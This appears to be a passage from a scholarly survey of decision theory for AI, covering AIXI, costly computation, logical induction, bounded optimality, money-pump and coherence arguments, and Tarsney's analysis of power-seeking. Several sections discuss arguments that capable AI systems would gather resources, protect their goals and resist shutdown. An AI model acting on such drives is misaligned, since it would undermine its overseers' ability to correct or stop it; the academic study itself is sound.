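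Wyeth defends AIXI in the forum post *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. He accepts that its boundary between agent and environment is unrealistic but suspects that a very small modification would be enough to handle it. He argues that people lived for thousands of years believing that their minds were separate from the physical world, while evolved patches such as pain protected them. He adds that standard language model training doesn't address the boundary either, yet many people expect those models to lead to general intelligence.

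Wyeth also thinks that critics rely too much on informal arguments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued that AIXI would learn physics, conclude that a computer was producing its actions, and decide that its choices made no difference. Wyeth replies that AIXI receives its own actions as a free input, so it doesn't need a more complicated physical explanation as long as its body does what it chose. If someone tampers with it so that its body sometimes does something else, it can learn that the environment affects whether its choices take effect. This could help it protect itself, although it would have to learn from damage that it survives. Another contributor points out that nobody has proved that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own hardware, even if we can't assume that it would learn not to.

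The sharpest disagreement concerns agents whose code other people can read. Soares argued that AIXI could not strike a bargain with someone reading its code by making its calculations visibly trustworthy, because it does not know that the environment can see them. Wyeth answers that such situations almost never occur, and that a person whose doctor was reading their brain scan would do little better. He adds that a practical version of AIXI could treat some of its calculations as actions, much as people can direct their attention. He also argues that a superintelligent CDT agent could foresee the danger and keep its code secret, or build a successor that nobody could exploit.

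Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which secrecy would come too late, because a researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if the copy shows that the agent would pay. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. An agent that follows CDT leaves its code alone, because changing itself now would have no effect on the copy. The researcher therefore predicts that it will pay and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million.

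## Does it matter that real agents must pay for thinking?

Most agents in these puzzles can think for as long as they like before they act. A real machine uses time, memory and electricity to think, and its situation may change before it finishes. Standard decision theory ignores these constraints. It assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience, and has already compared every available option.

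People fall well short of this. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines offering you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. You only have to say "181 and 457". The answer follows from simple arithmetic you already accept, so by the rules of probability you should be confident of it. Similarly, two ideal chess players who cared only about winning would know from the start whether one side could force a win, so one would resign or they would agree to a draw before making a move.

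Computers are much better at arithmetic, but they also soon reach limits. A robot with opinions about 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of the 2^50 (more than a quadrillion) combinations of answers. Checking that 140 beliefs are consistent by running through every combination of true and false means looking at about 1.4 × 10^42 cases. This would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*.

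### Doubting a mathematical fact

There are two reasons why you might not know what a computer is about to output. The output may depend on a coin toss that you didn't see, or on a calculation that you haven't had time to do. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, point out that probability theory deals well with the coin but has no room for the calculation. Let D be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7:

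1. If D is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies D.
2. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first.
3. So if D is true, its probability must be as high as that of "1 + 1 = 2", which is 1.
4. If D is false, the same argument applies to "not D", so the probability of D must be 0.

Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give D a probability of about 10%, but this breaks the laws of probability whether D is true or false.

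The usual argument for obeying those laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose. But suppose you give D a probability of 10% and therefore sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if D is true. If D is true, you are certain to lose 90 cents, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation knows this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every loss of this kind.

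One response is to let the agent consider mathematically impossible states of the world, such as one in which 91 is prime. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, do this so they can assign ordinary probabilities to the results of calculations the agent hasn't finished. This approach can represent the agent's doubt, but it doesn't explain how much doubt the agent should have. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises such models because keeping estimates in line with the laws of probability also takes computation, so an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to do it.

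### When is thinking worth the cost?

Suppose an agent has to choose between option A, worth 10, and option B, worth 16 if a certain digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. The agent hasn't calculated the digit and thinks even and odd are equally likely.

- If it chooses straight away, B has an expected value of (0.5 × 16) + (0.5 × 0) = 8, so it takes A and gets 10.
- If it calculates the digit first, it can take B when the digit is even and A when it is odd, for an expected value of (0.5 × 16) + (0.5 × 10) = 13.

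The calculation therefore adds 3 to the expected payoff. If doing it reduces the payoff by 2, the agent can expect 11 and should calculate. If doing it reduces the payoff by 4, the agent can expect only 9 and should take A without calculating.

The gain from calculating depends on p, the agent's probability that B is worth 16. It is 6p if p is below 0.625 and 10(1 − p) if p is above it. The gain is greatest, at 3.75, when p is 0.625 and the two options look equally good. If calculating reduces the payoff by 4, it is never worthwhile, whatever the value of p.

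Halpern and Pass account for the time and memory that thinking takes by having the agent choose a program instead of an action. The program's running time or memory use then counts against the agent's payoff. In one of their examples, you win $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, lose $1,000 for a wrong answer and get $1 for passing. Without a computer, it would be sensible to pass on most large numbers, although a logically omniscient agent would never pass.

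Their framework also assigns value to information that is worthless under standard theory. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to you, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits give you no information about the secret number, so by the usual calculation you should pay nothing for them. But knowing them reduces the number of combinations you have to try from about a trillion to about a million.

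The effort of thinking can also change what an agent believes. If each piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, a rational agent will stop once it is so confident in its conclusion that the next piece isn't worth the effort. Two agents who start with slightly different opinions can then be given the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, because one of them stops before the evidence starts to favor the other side.

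All of this assumes that the agent knows what thinking is worth. In the example with A and B, we worked out the gain of 3 for the agent. Suppose the calculation reduces the payoff by 2, and working out whether to do it reduces the payoff by another 1.5. An agent that does both can expect 13 − 2 − 1.5 = 9.5, which is less than it would get by taking A at once. It could first work out whether the question was worth considering, but that would take time too, and the same problem would recur without end. Russell and Subramanian add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that finding the best way to think about a decision is often harder than the decision itself.

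The economist Herbert Simon suggested that people should take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone looking for a flat would set a standard and take the first flat that meets it. They wouldn't have to compare every flat in the city, but they would still have to choose the standard. The *Resource Bounded Agents* article mentions the worry that choosing a good standard may be as hard as finding the best flat.

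An agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it, so Schwarz suggests that habits, plans and even obeying orders can lead to the best act with very little calculation. An agent that follows a habit avoids the regress, but this doesn't settle which habits it should have.

### Wang and Hammer's case against the standard model

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thinks that the standard theory is the wrong place to start. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, argue that decision theory and reinforcement learning are unsuitable for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a machine that can cope with problems nobody prepared it for. Wang and Hammer object to four assumptions:

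- The agent selects from a list of available actions. A general system often has to invent its actions by combining simpler ones, usually in infinitely many possible ways.
- It has a probability for each state that an action could lead to. Its beliefs usually describe only part of a situation, and may contradict one another without its noticing.
- A single function gives the value of every state. A general system has several goals, which conflict and change over time.
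- It can afford the computation. Even an efficient algorithm may be too slow when problems arrive unexpectedly, each with its own deadline.

Their alternative is a program called NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It attaches two numbers to each belief, based on the evidence so far. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it, its frequency is w⁺/w and its confidence is w/(w + 1). Three favourable cases out of four give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. Thirty out of forty give the same frequency but a confidence of about 0.98. These numbers are not probabilities, and they don't have to be consistent across all of NARS's beliefs.

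NARS scores how desirable something is in a similar way, by weighing evidence about whether it would help or harm the system's goals. It evaluates possible goals one at a time rather than comparing a complete list of actions, and revises its answer as it considers others. How many it considers depends on how much time it has, so it may treat the same problem differently when it has less time. This shows that a program can make decisions without the four assumptions, but not that it decides better than a program that approximates the standard theory.

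Wang had defended a similar view in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AI safety. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition AIXI isn't intelligent, and Wang considered most conclusions about it irrelevant to systems like NARS. Muehlhauser answered that his broader definition, the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, covered both AIXI and systems like NARS.

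They also disagreed about how limited resources affect a machine's goals. Wang expected an adaptive system to derive new goals from its experience, some of which might conflict with its original goals. Its designers therefore couldn't guarantee its safety and would have to rely largely on educating it. Muehlhauser agreed that its intermediate goals would change, but thought that an advanced system would protect its final goals, because it would be more likely to achieve them if it still had them later. He added that the more knowledge and resources a system has, the more confidently we can predict that it will succeed. On this view, the standard model becomes more accurate as machines improve. But a more powerful machine may also take on harder problems, so its resources could remain insufficient in Wang's sense.

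### Do limited agents need an ideal to approximate?

Wang and Hammer argue that deciding well without enough resources is a different problem from deciding well with enough, and has a different solution. They therefore reject even the modest view that decision theory describes an ideal for real systems to approximate.

Defenders of the ideal answer that some limited agents still come closer to it than others. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but a careful adult checks more of them than a young child does, and seems more rational as a result. Engineers have also had a lot of success by starting from expected utility and simplifying. For example, if a robot's world can be in any of 100 states at each of ten moments, there are 100^10 possible histories. Assuming that each state depends only on the previous one cuts the number of probabilities the robot has to store to less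 than a million.

But philosophers often stop at the ideal without adding realistic limits. It can also be unclear what counts as close to the ideal. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, notes that the answer may depend on the environment, for example on whether an agent's success in the actual world matters more than its success in remote possible ones. And a closer approximation can do worse than a cruder one. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would always find the right move eventually but might take 10^50 times too long, and so would lose every game on time. A cruder program that moves within the time limit is much better.

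These objections show that a designer needs a way to measure how good an imperfect agent is, though ideals may still be useful. One possibility is to measure the results the agent gets on the machine it actually runs on.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. In symbols, the best program is

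l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in the environments E. Any time spent thinking affects V, because the world carries on in the meantime. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess. Nobody knows which.

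They could find the best program for much simpler machines, which choose among ready-made procedures. Each procedure takes a known amount of time and has a known quality, meaning the average reward from following its recommendation. For three procedures from their paper, the table gives the expected reward from running each one alone, with no reward if it hasn't finished by the deadline.

| Procedure | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
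|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, quality 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds, quality 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds, quality 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total reduction. If the deadline is unpredictable, it can be better to run several procedures in order, starting with a quick one so that some answer is ready early. In their model of a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten addresses, the best sequence of neural networks needed no extra hardware and did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived at around six a minute.

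They also describe a program for machines whose designers don't know what kind of deadline to expect. It runs the best program for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at every moment is at least as good as that of a program designed for the right kind of deadline. This is because, however long the other program has had, the runs up to and including the first one at least that long take less than four times as long in total.

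A bounded-optimal machine's program already determines how long it thinks about each problem, so the machine doesn't have to decide. But the designer has to find that program, and the theory leaves out the effort this takes.

### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method for forming beliefs about mathematical statements. It models these beliefs as prices in a market where each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. It revises its prices each day as a slow theorem prover produces new proofs. The traders are programs whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking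 only a limited loss.

This requirement is much weaker than ruling out every sure profit. The bookmaker who knows one digit of π can still take 90 cents, but can't keep doing so forever by any method quick enough to fall under the requirement.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets this standard, and that several kinds of good reasoning follow from it:

- Prices settle down. If the price of a share kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
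- The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits, if no quick method predicts them any better.
- If a quick program produces an endless list of provable statements, the agent learns to believe each one when it appears, even if proving it would take far longer.
- The agent can handle some statements about itself. For "the agent's price for this statement today is below 50 cents", its price approaches 50 cents.
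- In the limit, its probabilities obey the ordinary laws.

These guarantees are mostly about the long run. The *ARCHES* report notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation the agent needs for a particular task. The algorithm also wastes computing power and doesn't choose what to think about, so our agent could not use it to decide whether to spend 2 to find out what option B is worth. Garrabrant and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a logical inductor has good beliefs about what would follow from something false, which an agent may need when it considers actions it won't take.

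### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a theory of choice that doesn't require those beliefs. Suppose one option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6 for certain. The standard advice is to calculate the digit before choosing, which is probably impossible in practice. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, it should take the 0.6.

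In a second example, one option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take and that the other one was better. So no logically omniscient agent can always take the better option.

Their theory concerns an agent that faces a long series of decisions. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. They call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

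- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent can go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

If the agent faces the first example repeatedly, with a new digit each time, the hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 0.6" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.6. Its estimates can't exceed its average reward in the long run, so it must earn at least 0.6 on average. Betting on digits it can't predict earns only 0.5, so it learns to take the sure payment almost every time. By the same argument, it learns to take the sure 0.5 in the second example.

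Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such agents are possible, using a design in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards runs out of money. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, though under mild conditions some extra time is unavoidable. They also proved that the agent earns at least as much on average as any option it can easily identify and show to be safe. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to one-box. Two of these agents can settle on cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, although each tries only to do well in the current round.

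Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with bounded optimality, which avoids the difficulty by leaving the problem to the agent's designer. Their agents are easier to construct, but are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the long run. The theory gives no guidance on the first digit of π. The researchers argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

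### Are rival decision theories rules of thumb?

The forum post *Decision theories as heuristics* suggests that limited thinking also explains some of the disagreement between CDT and EDT. According to the post, people who contrast the two in Newcomb's problem often apply each as a rule of thumb to the most obvious features of the story, and either might give a different answer with more careful thought.

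For example, a causal agent that didn't understand how the predictor worked might allow a small chance, ε, that its choice really does affect what is in the closed box. If it does, taking one box is worth $999,000 more. If it doesn't, taking both is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever

ε × 999,000 > (1 − ε) × 1,000

which means whenever ε is above 0.001. An evidential agent, for its part, could take into account all the ordinary evidence that causes never work backwards in time, and might conceivably take both boxes.

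According to the post, people should say whether they are discussing an ideal or a rule of thumb. For rules of thumb, it matters how much computation each one takes and how detailed a description it needs. CDT might be the best rule when there are no other agents, or only very simple ones. Updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy as if before making any observations, might be better when the other agents are too complicated to model.

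Soares replied that the link between the choice and the box isn't causal, so a better causal model would not reveal it. As in his paper with Fallenstein, he wanted to find the ideal before looking for rules of thumb. The author answered that we can often tell which of two rules works better without knowing the ideal. Another commenter said that a driver alone on the road who can't remember which exits he has passed also needs updateless decision theory, so it isn't only for dealing with other agents. The author agreed that this problem was about ideals.

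The post probably accounts for some arguments in which people have imagined the predictor differently, but it doesn't account for the whole dispute. CDT and EDT still disagree when the agent is certain that its choice can't affect the box and that the prediction is 99% reliable, even though the calculations then take only a few lines.

### What survives a price on thinking?

We can test the assumption that thinking is free by subtracting an amount from the agent's payoff when it thinks, and raising that amount from zero. In the example with A and B, an agent that would lose less than 3 by calculating chooses the same option as one that thinks for free. If it would lose more than 3, it always takes A, while the agent that thinks for free takes B half the time. For this choice, the assumption is therefore simplifying when the loss is below 3 and naive when it is above 3. The umbrella problem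 and the usual version of Newcomb's problem need so little arithmetic that a modest loss from thinking doesn't change the agent's choice.

Some results in game theory are much more sensitive to whether thinking lowers a player's payoff, including the random equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a fixed move and 2 for choosing at random. If your opponent plays at random, every move does equally well on average, so you do better by always playing rock than by randomizing. Your opponent should then always play paper, you should switch to scissors, and the cycle continues, so no equilibrium exists.

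The equilibrium disappears however small the extra charge for randomising is. But if both players go on choosing at random, neither can gain more than that charge by switching, so random play is still nearly an equilibrium when the charge is small. Halpern and Pass also proved that equilibria do exist under certain conditions, one of which is that randomising carries no extra charge.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes limiting an agent's computation instead of subtracting utility for it. A limit can change which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. When two unlimited players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, the only equilibrium outcome is that they always defect. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham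 Neyman's about players that are simple programs with limited memory. Unless the number of states in each program's memory grows exponentially with the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which the programs mostly cooperate. It would therefore be naive to assume from the unlimited model that such programs must defect.

The argument that rational agents never accept a sure loss still holds in a weaker form. An agent that hasn't done the arithmetic can lose to someone who has, but logical inductors and boundedly rational inductive agents don't keep losing in the same easily detectable way forever. This guarantee is somewhat useful for a program that makes millions of similar decisions, but much less so for one that may not survive its first mistake.

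Even Halpern and Pass reduce a player's utility only for running a program, not for working out which program is best. They consider this reasonable for players with enough experience to know how each program behaves. A machine in an unfamiliar situation doesn't have that experience, so the search would reduce its utility too.

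## Should capable AI systems be modelled as maximising expected utility?

The last of the four assumptions is that an agent's preferences are complete and consistent. People's preferences often aren't, and a machine's need not be either unless its designers make sure of it. But a well-known argument in AI safety holds that any sufficiently capable machine will behave as if it had such preferences, however people build it:

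1. Highly capable AI systems will avoid exploitation. They won't make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off by their own standards.
2. An agent can avoid exploitation in every situation only if it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
3. So we can model highly capable AI systems as maximising expected utility.

People who accept this conclusion often go on to argue that such systems will gather resources and resist shutdown.

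The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions and to act roughly like the rational agents of economics. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that evolution and market competition remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, whereas a machine that examines its own code can look for every possible weakness and fix those it can without using too many resources. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, developed the second premise through a series of small examples.

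### How a money pump works

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. One of Yudkowsky's examples is someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. If this person starts with a mushroom slice and will pay 1 cent to swap any slice for one they prefer, three swaps leave them with mushroom again and 3 cents poorer.

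| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mushroom | pineapple | 1 cent |
| 2 | pineapple | onion | 2 cents |
| 3 | onion | mushroom | 3 cents |

They finish with the slice they started with and are 3 cents poorer. A trader could take all their money by repeating the cycle. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion.

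Someone who knew about all three offers in advance would escape this pump. They would see that taking the onion slice leads to mushroom, so the second trade in effect exchanges pineapple for mushroom. They would refuse it and keep the pineapple. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore looks for harder cases, in which an agent that knows what is coming still pays for something it could have kept for free.

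An agent with a consistent ranking can still lose out by trading at inconsistent rates. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. To rule out such losses, her trades have to fit some set of relative values for the fruits, which we can write as utilities. Yudkowsky argues that, by similar reasoning about gambles, an agent must act as if it weighted its utilities by probabilities.

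### Options an agent can't rank

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains why this is a restriction. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

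Let A be the egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either of them. It starts with A+, and a trader makes two offers:

1. The trader offers B for A+. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A for B. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

The agent has now lost a dollar, although neither trade went against its preferences.

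Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent can keep B but can't take A, so it avoids the loss without having to decide how the album compares with the egg.

The rule can't make the agent refuse a trade it positively wants if its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has. Suppose the agent turned down X, now holds B, and is offered Y, which the rule blocks because Y is worse than X. If the agent wanted the trade, it would prefer Y to B. Since it prefers X to Y, it would by transitivity also prefer X to B, so the rule would not have let it take B after turning down X.

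Thornley's own proof also covers agents that may have to give up what they hold. It assumes that the agent knows in advance what it will be offered and can predict its own later choices. Thornley has since become less sure that advance knowledge is a reasonable assumption about advanced AI. This assumption matters for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Such an agent might choose C over A, pay a cent to swap C for B, and pay another cent to swap B for A. If it had foreseen these offers, it would have chosen A at the start. Without foresight, the rule still prevents the loss, but only by making the agent refuse a swap it wants, from C to B.

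### Do any theorems prove the second premise?

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk needless losses. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves this:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It contains nothing about losses.
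- Savage's theorem is similar, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only what an agent believes, not what it prefers.
- The complete class theorem concerns policies that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. It proves that all such policies maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

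Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical. Continuity means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you will trade B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if it is low enough.

Rohin Shah replied that all theorems have assumptions and that a short description in English can't list them all. He offered a simple theorem. If an agent can name the amount it would pay to move between any two situations, and no series of moves that ends where it began costs it money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Shah acknowledged that an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an absence of cycles is weaker than transitivity.

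Shah and Thornley agree that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences, it must act as if maximising expected utility or be liable to choose dominated policies. Shah thinks that leaving out the condition about preferences was a minor omission. Thornley, looking back a year later, thought it a serious one, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Thornley is right, because assuming that a machine has complete preferences doesn't show that it will have them. Shah also thinks that the theorems can't establish a danger from AI without a separate argument that AI systems will have goals.

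Gustafsson offers a money-pump argument for completeness. It relies on the view that a rational agent's preferences between two options should not depend on what it turned down earlier, and this view rules out Thornley's remedy. His money-pump arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness.

### Would a capable system avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both premises as they stand, mostly on different grounds from Thornley's. He suspects the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model how AI systems behave. His objection to the second premise is about continuity.

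An AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of it, and the same penny to remove a 0.1% chance or any smaller one. This violates the continuity axiom, but the AI isn't accepting a sure loss, because each payment reduces a risk it cares about. Gustafsson found no convincing money pump for continuity either. Bales suggests that we could keep the axiom anyway, as an assumption that makes the model easier to use. It is probably a simplifying assumption for a system that books flights, but it would be naive for one that gives some outcomes infinite weight.

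The first premise is also doubtful. *AI prediction case study 5* objected to Omohundro's argument on the grounds that a theorem about exploitable agents does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. Bales compares the advantages and disadvantages of becoming one. A weakness does no harm unless someone exploits it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and having the right goods to trade. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose out to fraud, threats or a better-informed investor. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive in very competitive markets.

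Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers might protect the system's money more effectively by putting the same effort into making it better at finance. Satisfying the axioms exactly can require an impractical amount of computation. An AI with inconsistent preferences may not prefer a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor would prefer A to C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

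In place of the original argument, Bales proposes that development will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, most strongly in situations that they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. We might therefore expect an AI currency trader to quote consistent exchange rates, but we have much less reason to expect it to have consistent preferences about outcomes it never has to choose between. Bales recommends using expected utility alongside other models, such as game theory, without treating any of them as the single correct one.

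### What might push a machine towards complete preferences?

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that perfect consistency takes too much computation. He argued that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, any remaining inconsistencies may be too subtle for us to notice, so we can treat it as consistent even if it isn't. This is a good defence of the model for some purposes, but it works better for hidden cycles in the machine's preferences than for preferential gaps. People could detect a gap by making one option slightly better and checking whether the machine's choices change.

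Training might also remove gaps in an agent's preferences. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, where the learner can always tell what state it is in, at least one best policy takes a single definite action in each state. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines preference by behaviour, so that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, a learner that ends up with a policy of definite actions has complete preferences. Thornley accepts that future AI systems may well be maximisers if people train them in the usual way, and denies only that the theorems and money pumps give us reason to expect it.

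The most direct reply to Thornley is that an agent with gaps would have reason to get rid of them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell discuss treating such an agent as a committee whose members each maximise a utility function of their own. Suppose that there are two members and that the committee accepts a change only if neither member loses by it. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability:

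- The first offer gives one member 3 units of utility and costs the other member 1.
- The second offer has the same effects with the members' roles reversed.

The committee would refuse either offer. But if the members agree beforehand to accept whichever one arrives, each can expect to gain (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 1) = 1. They should therefore sign a contract to do so, and the committee will then respond to these offers like a single agent that adds the two utilities together. By the same reasoning, an agent with incomplete preferences would tend to commit itself in advance, or rewrite itself, in ways that complete those preferences.

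A forum commenter answered that contracts can take a lot of resources to make, and that rational parties with private information sometimes fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* instead proposes a rule for choosing over time and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the example, the agent could plan to accept either offer, and it could follow that plan without changing what it wants because it would have no preference against accepting whichever offer arrived. It would still behave as a maximiser would for those offers. The committee argument therefore gives good reason to expect something like complete preferences over trades that an agent can foresee, but little reason to expect every gap in its preferences to disappear.

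### The triviality objection

Even if all capable systems maximise expected utility, knowing this may not help us predict what they will do. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but each trade may have given it what it wanted. It might value a banana more than an apple at the first moment, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third.

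Any behaviour can be described as maximising utility in the same way, by assigning a utility of 1 to each action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other action. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

This freedom also undermines the money pump. If utilities can depend on the whole history of what happens, the pizza buyer may simply like making those three trades, and then the 3 cents weren't wasted. The buyer has lost something only if we assume they care about nothing but the pizza and the money. The conclusion of the exploitation argument is therefore empty if outcomes are whole histories, because every agent then counts as a maximiser. Defining outcomes more narrowly, as things like pizza and money, makes the conclusion informative, but then we need evidence that the machine cares about nothing else.

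Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that follows it may accept A in exchange for B, but refuse the same trade if it has already turned down A+. No utility function that considers only what the agent ends up with can describe this behaviour, although one that considers whole histories can.

To get predictions from the model, we therefore have to restrict which utility functions a machine might have. Bales suggests two possible ways to do this. We could study existing systems, for example by measuring how consistent their choices are, and assume that later systems will resemble them. Or we could argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. But once we know that much about a system's goals, that knowledge may be more useful for predicting its behaviour than the fact that it maximises expected utility.

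### What follows if an agent does maximise

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) shows how much we can predict about an agent from a few restrictions. He is sceptical of the exploitation argument but, to see what follows, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities attach only to final outcomes, not to the actions that lead to them. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he supposes that its utility function comes from a random process that doesn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of utilities. He also supposes that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

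An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and it will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern. A destroyed agent can't do anything, while a surviving one has many options, including doing nothing, which would have roughly the same result as being destroyed.

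Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions:

- In position P, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- In position Q, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Expected utility in P | Expected utility in Q |
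|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

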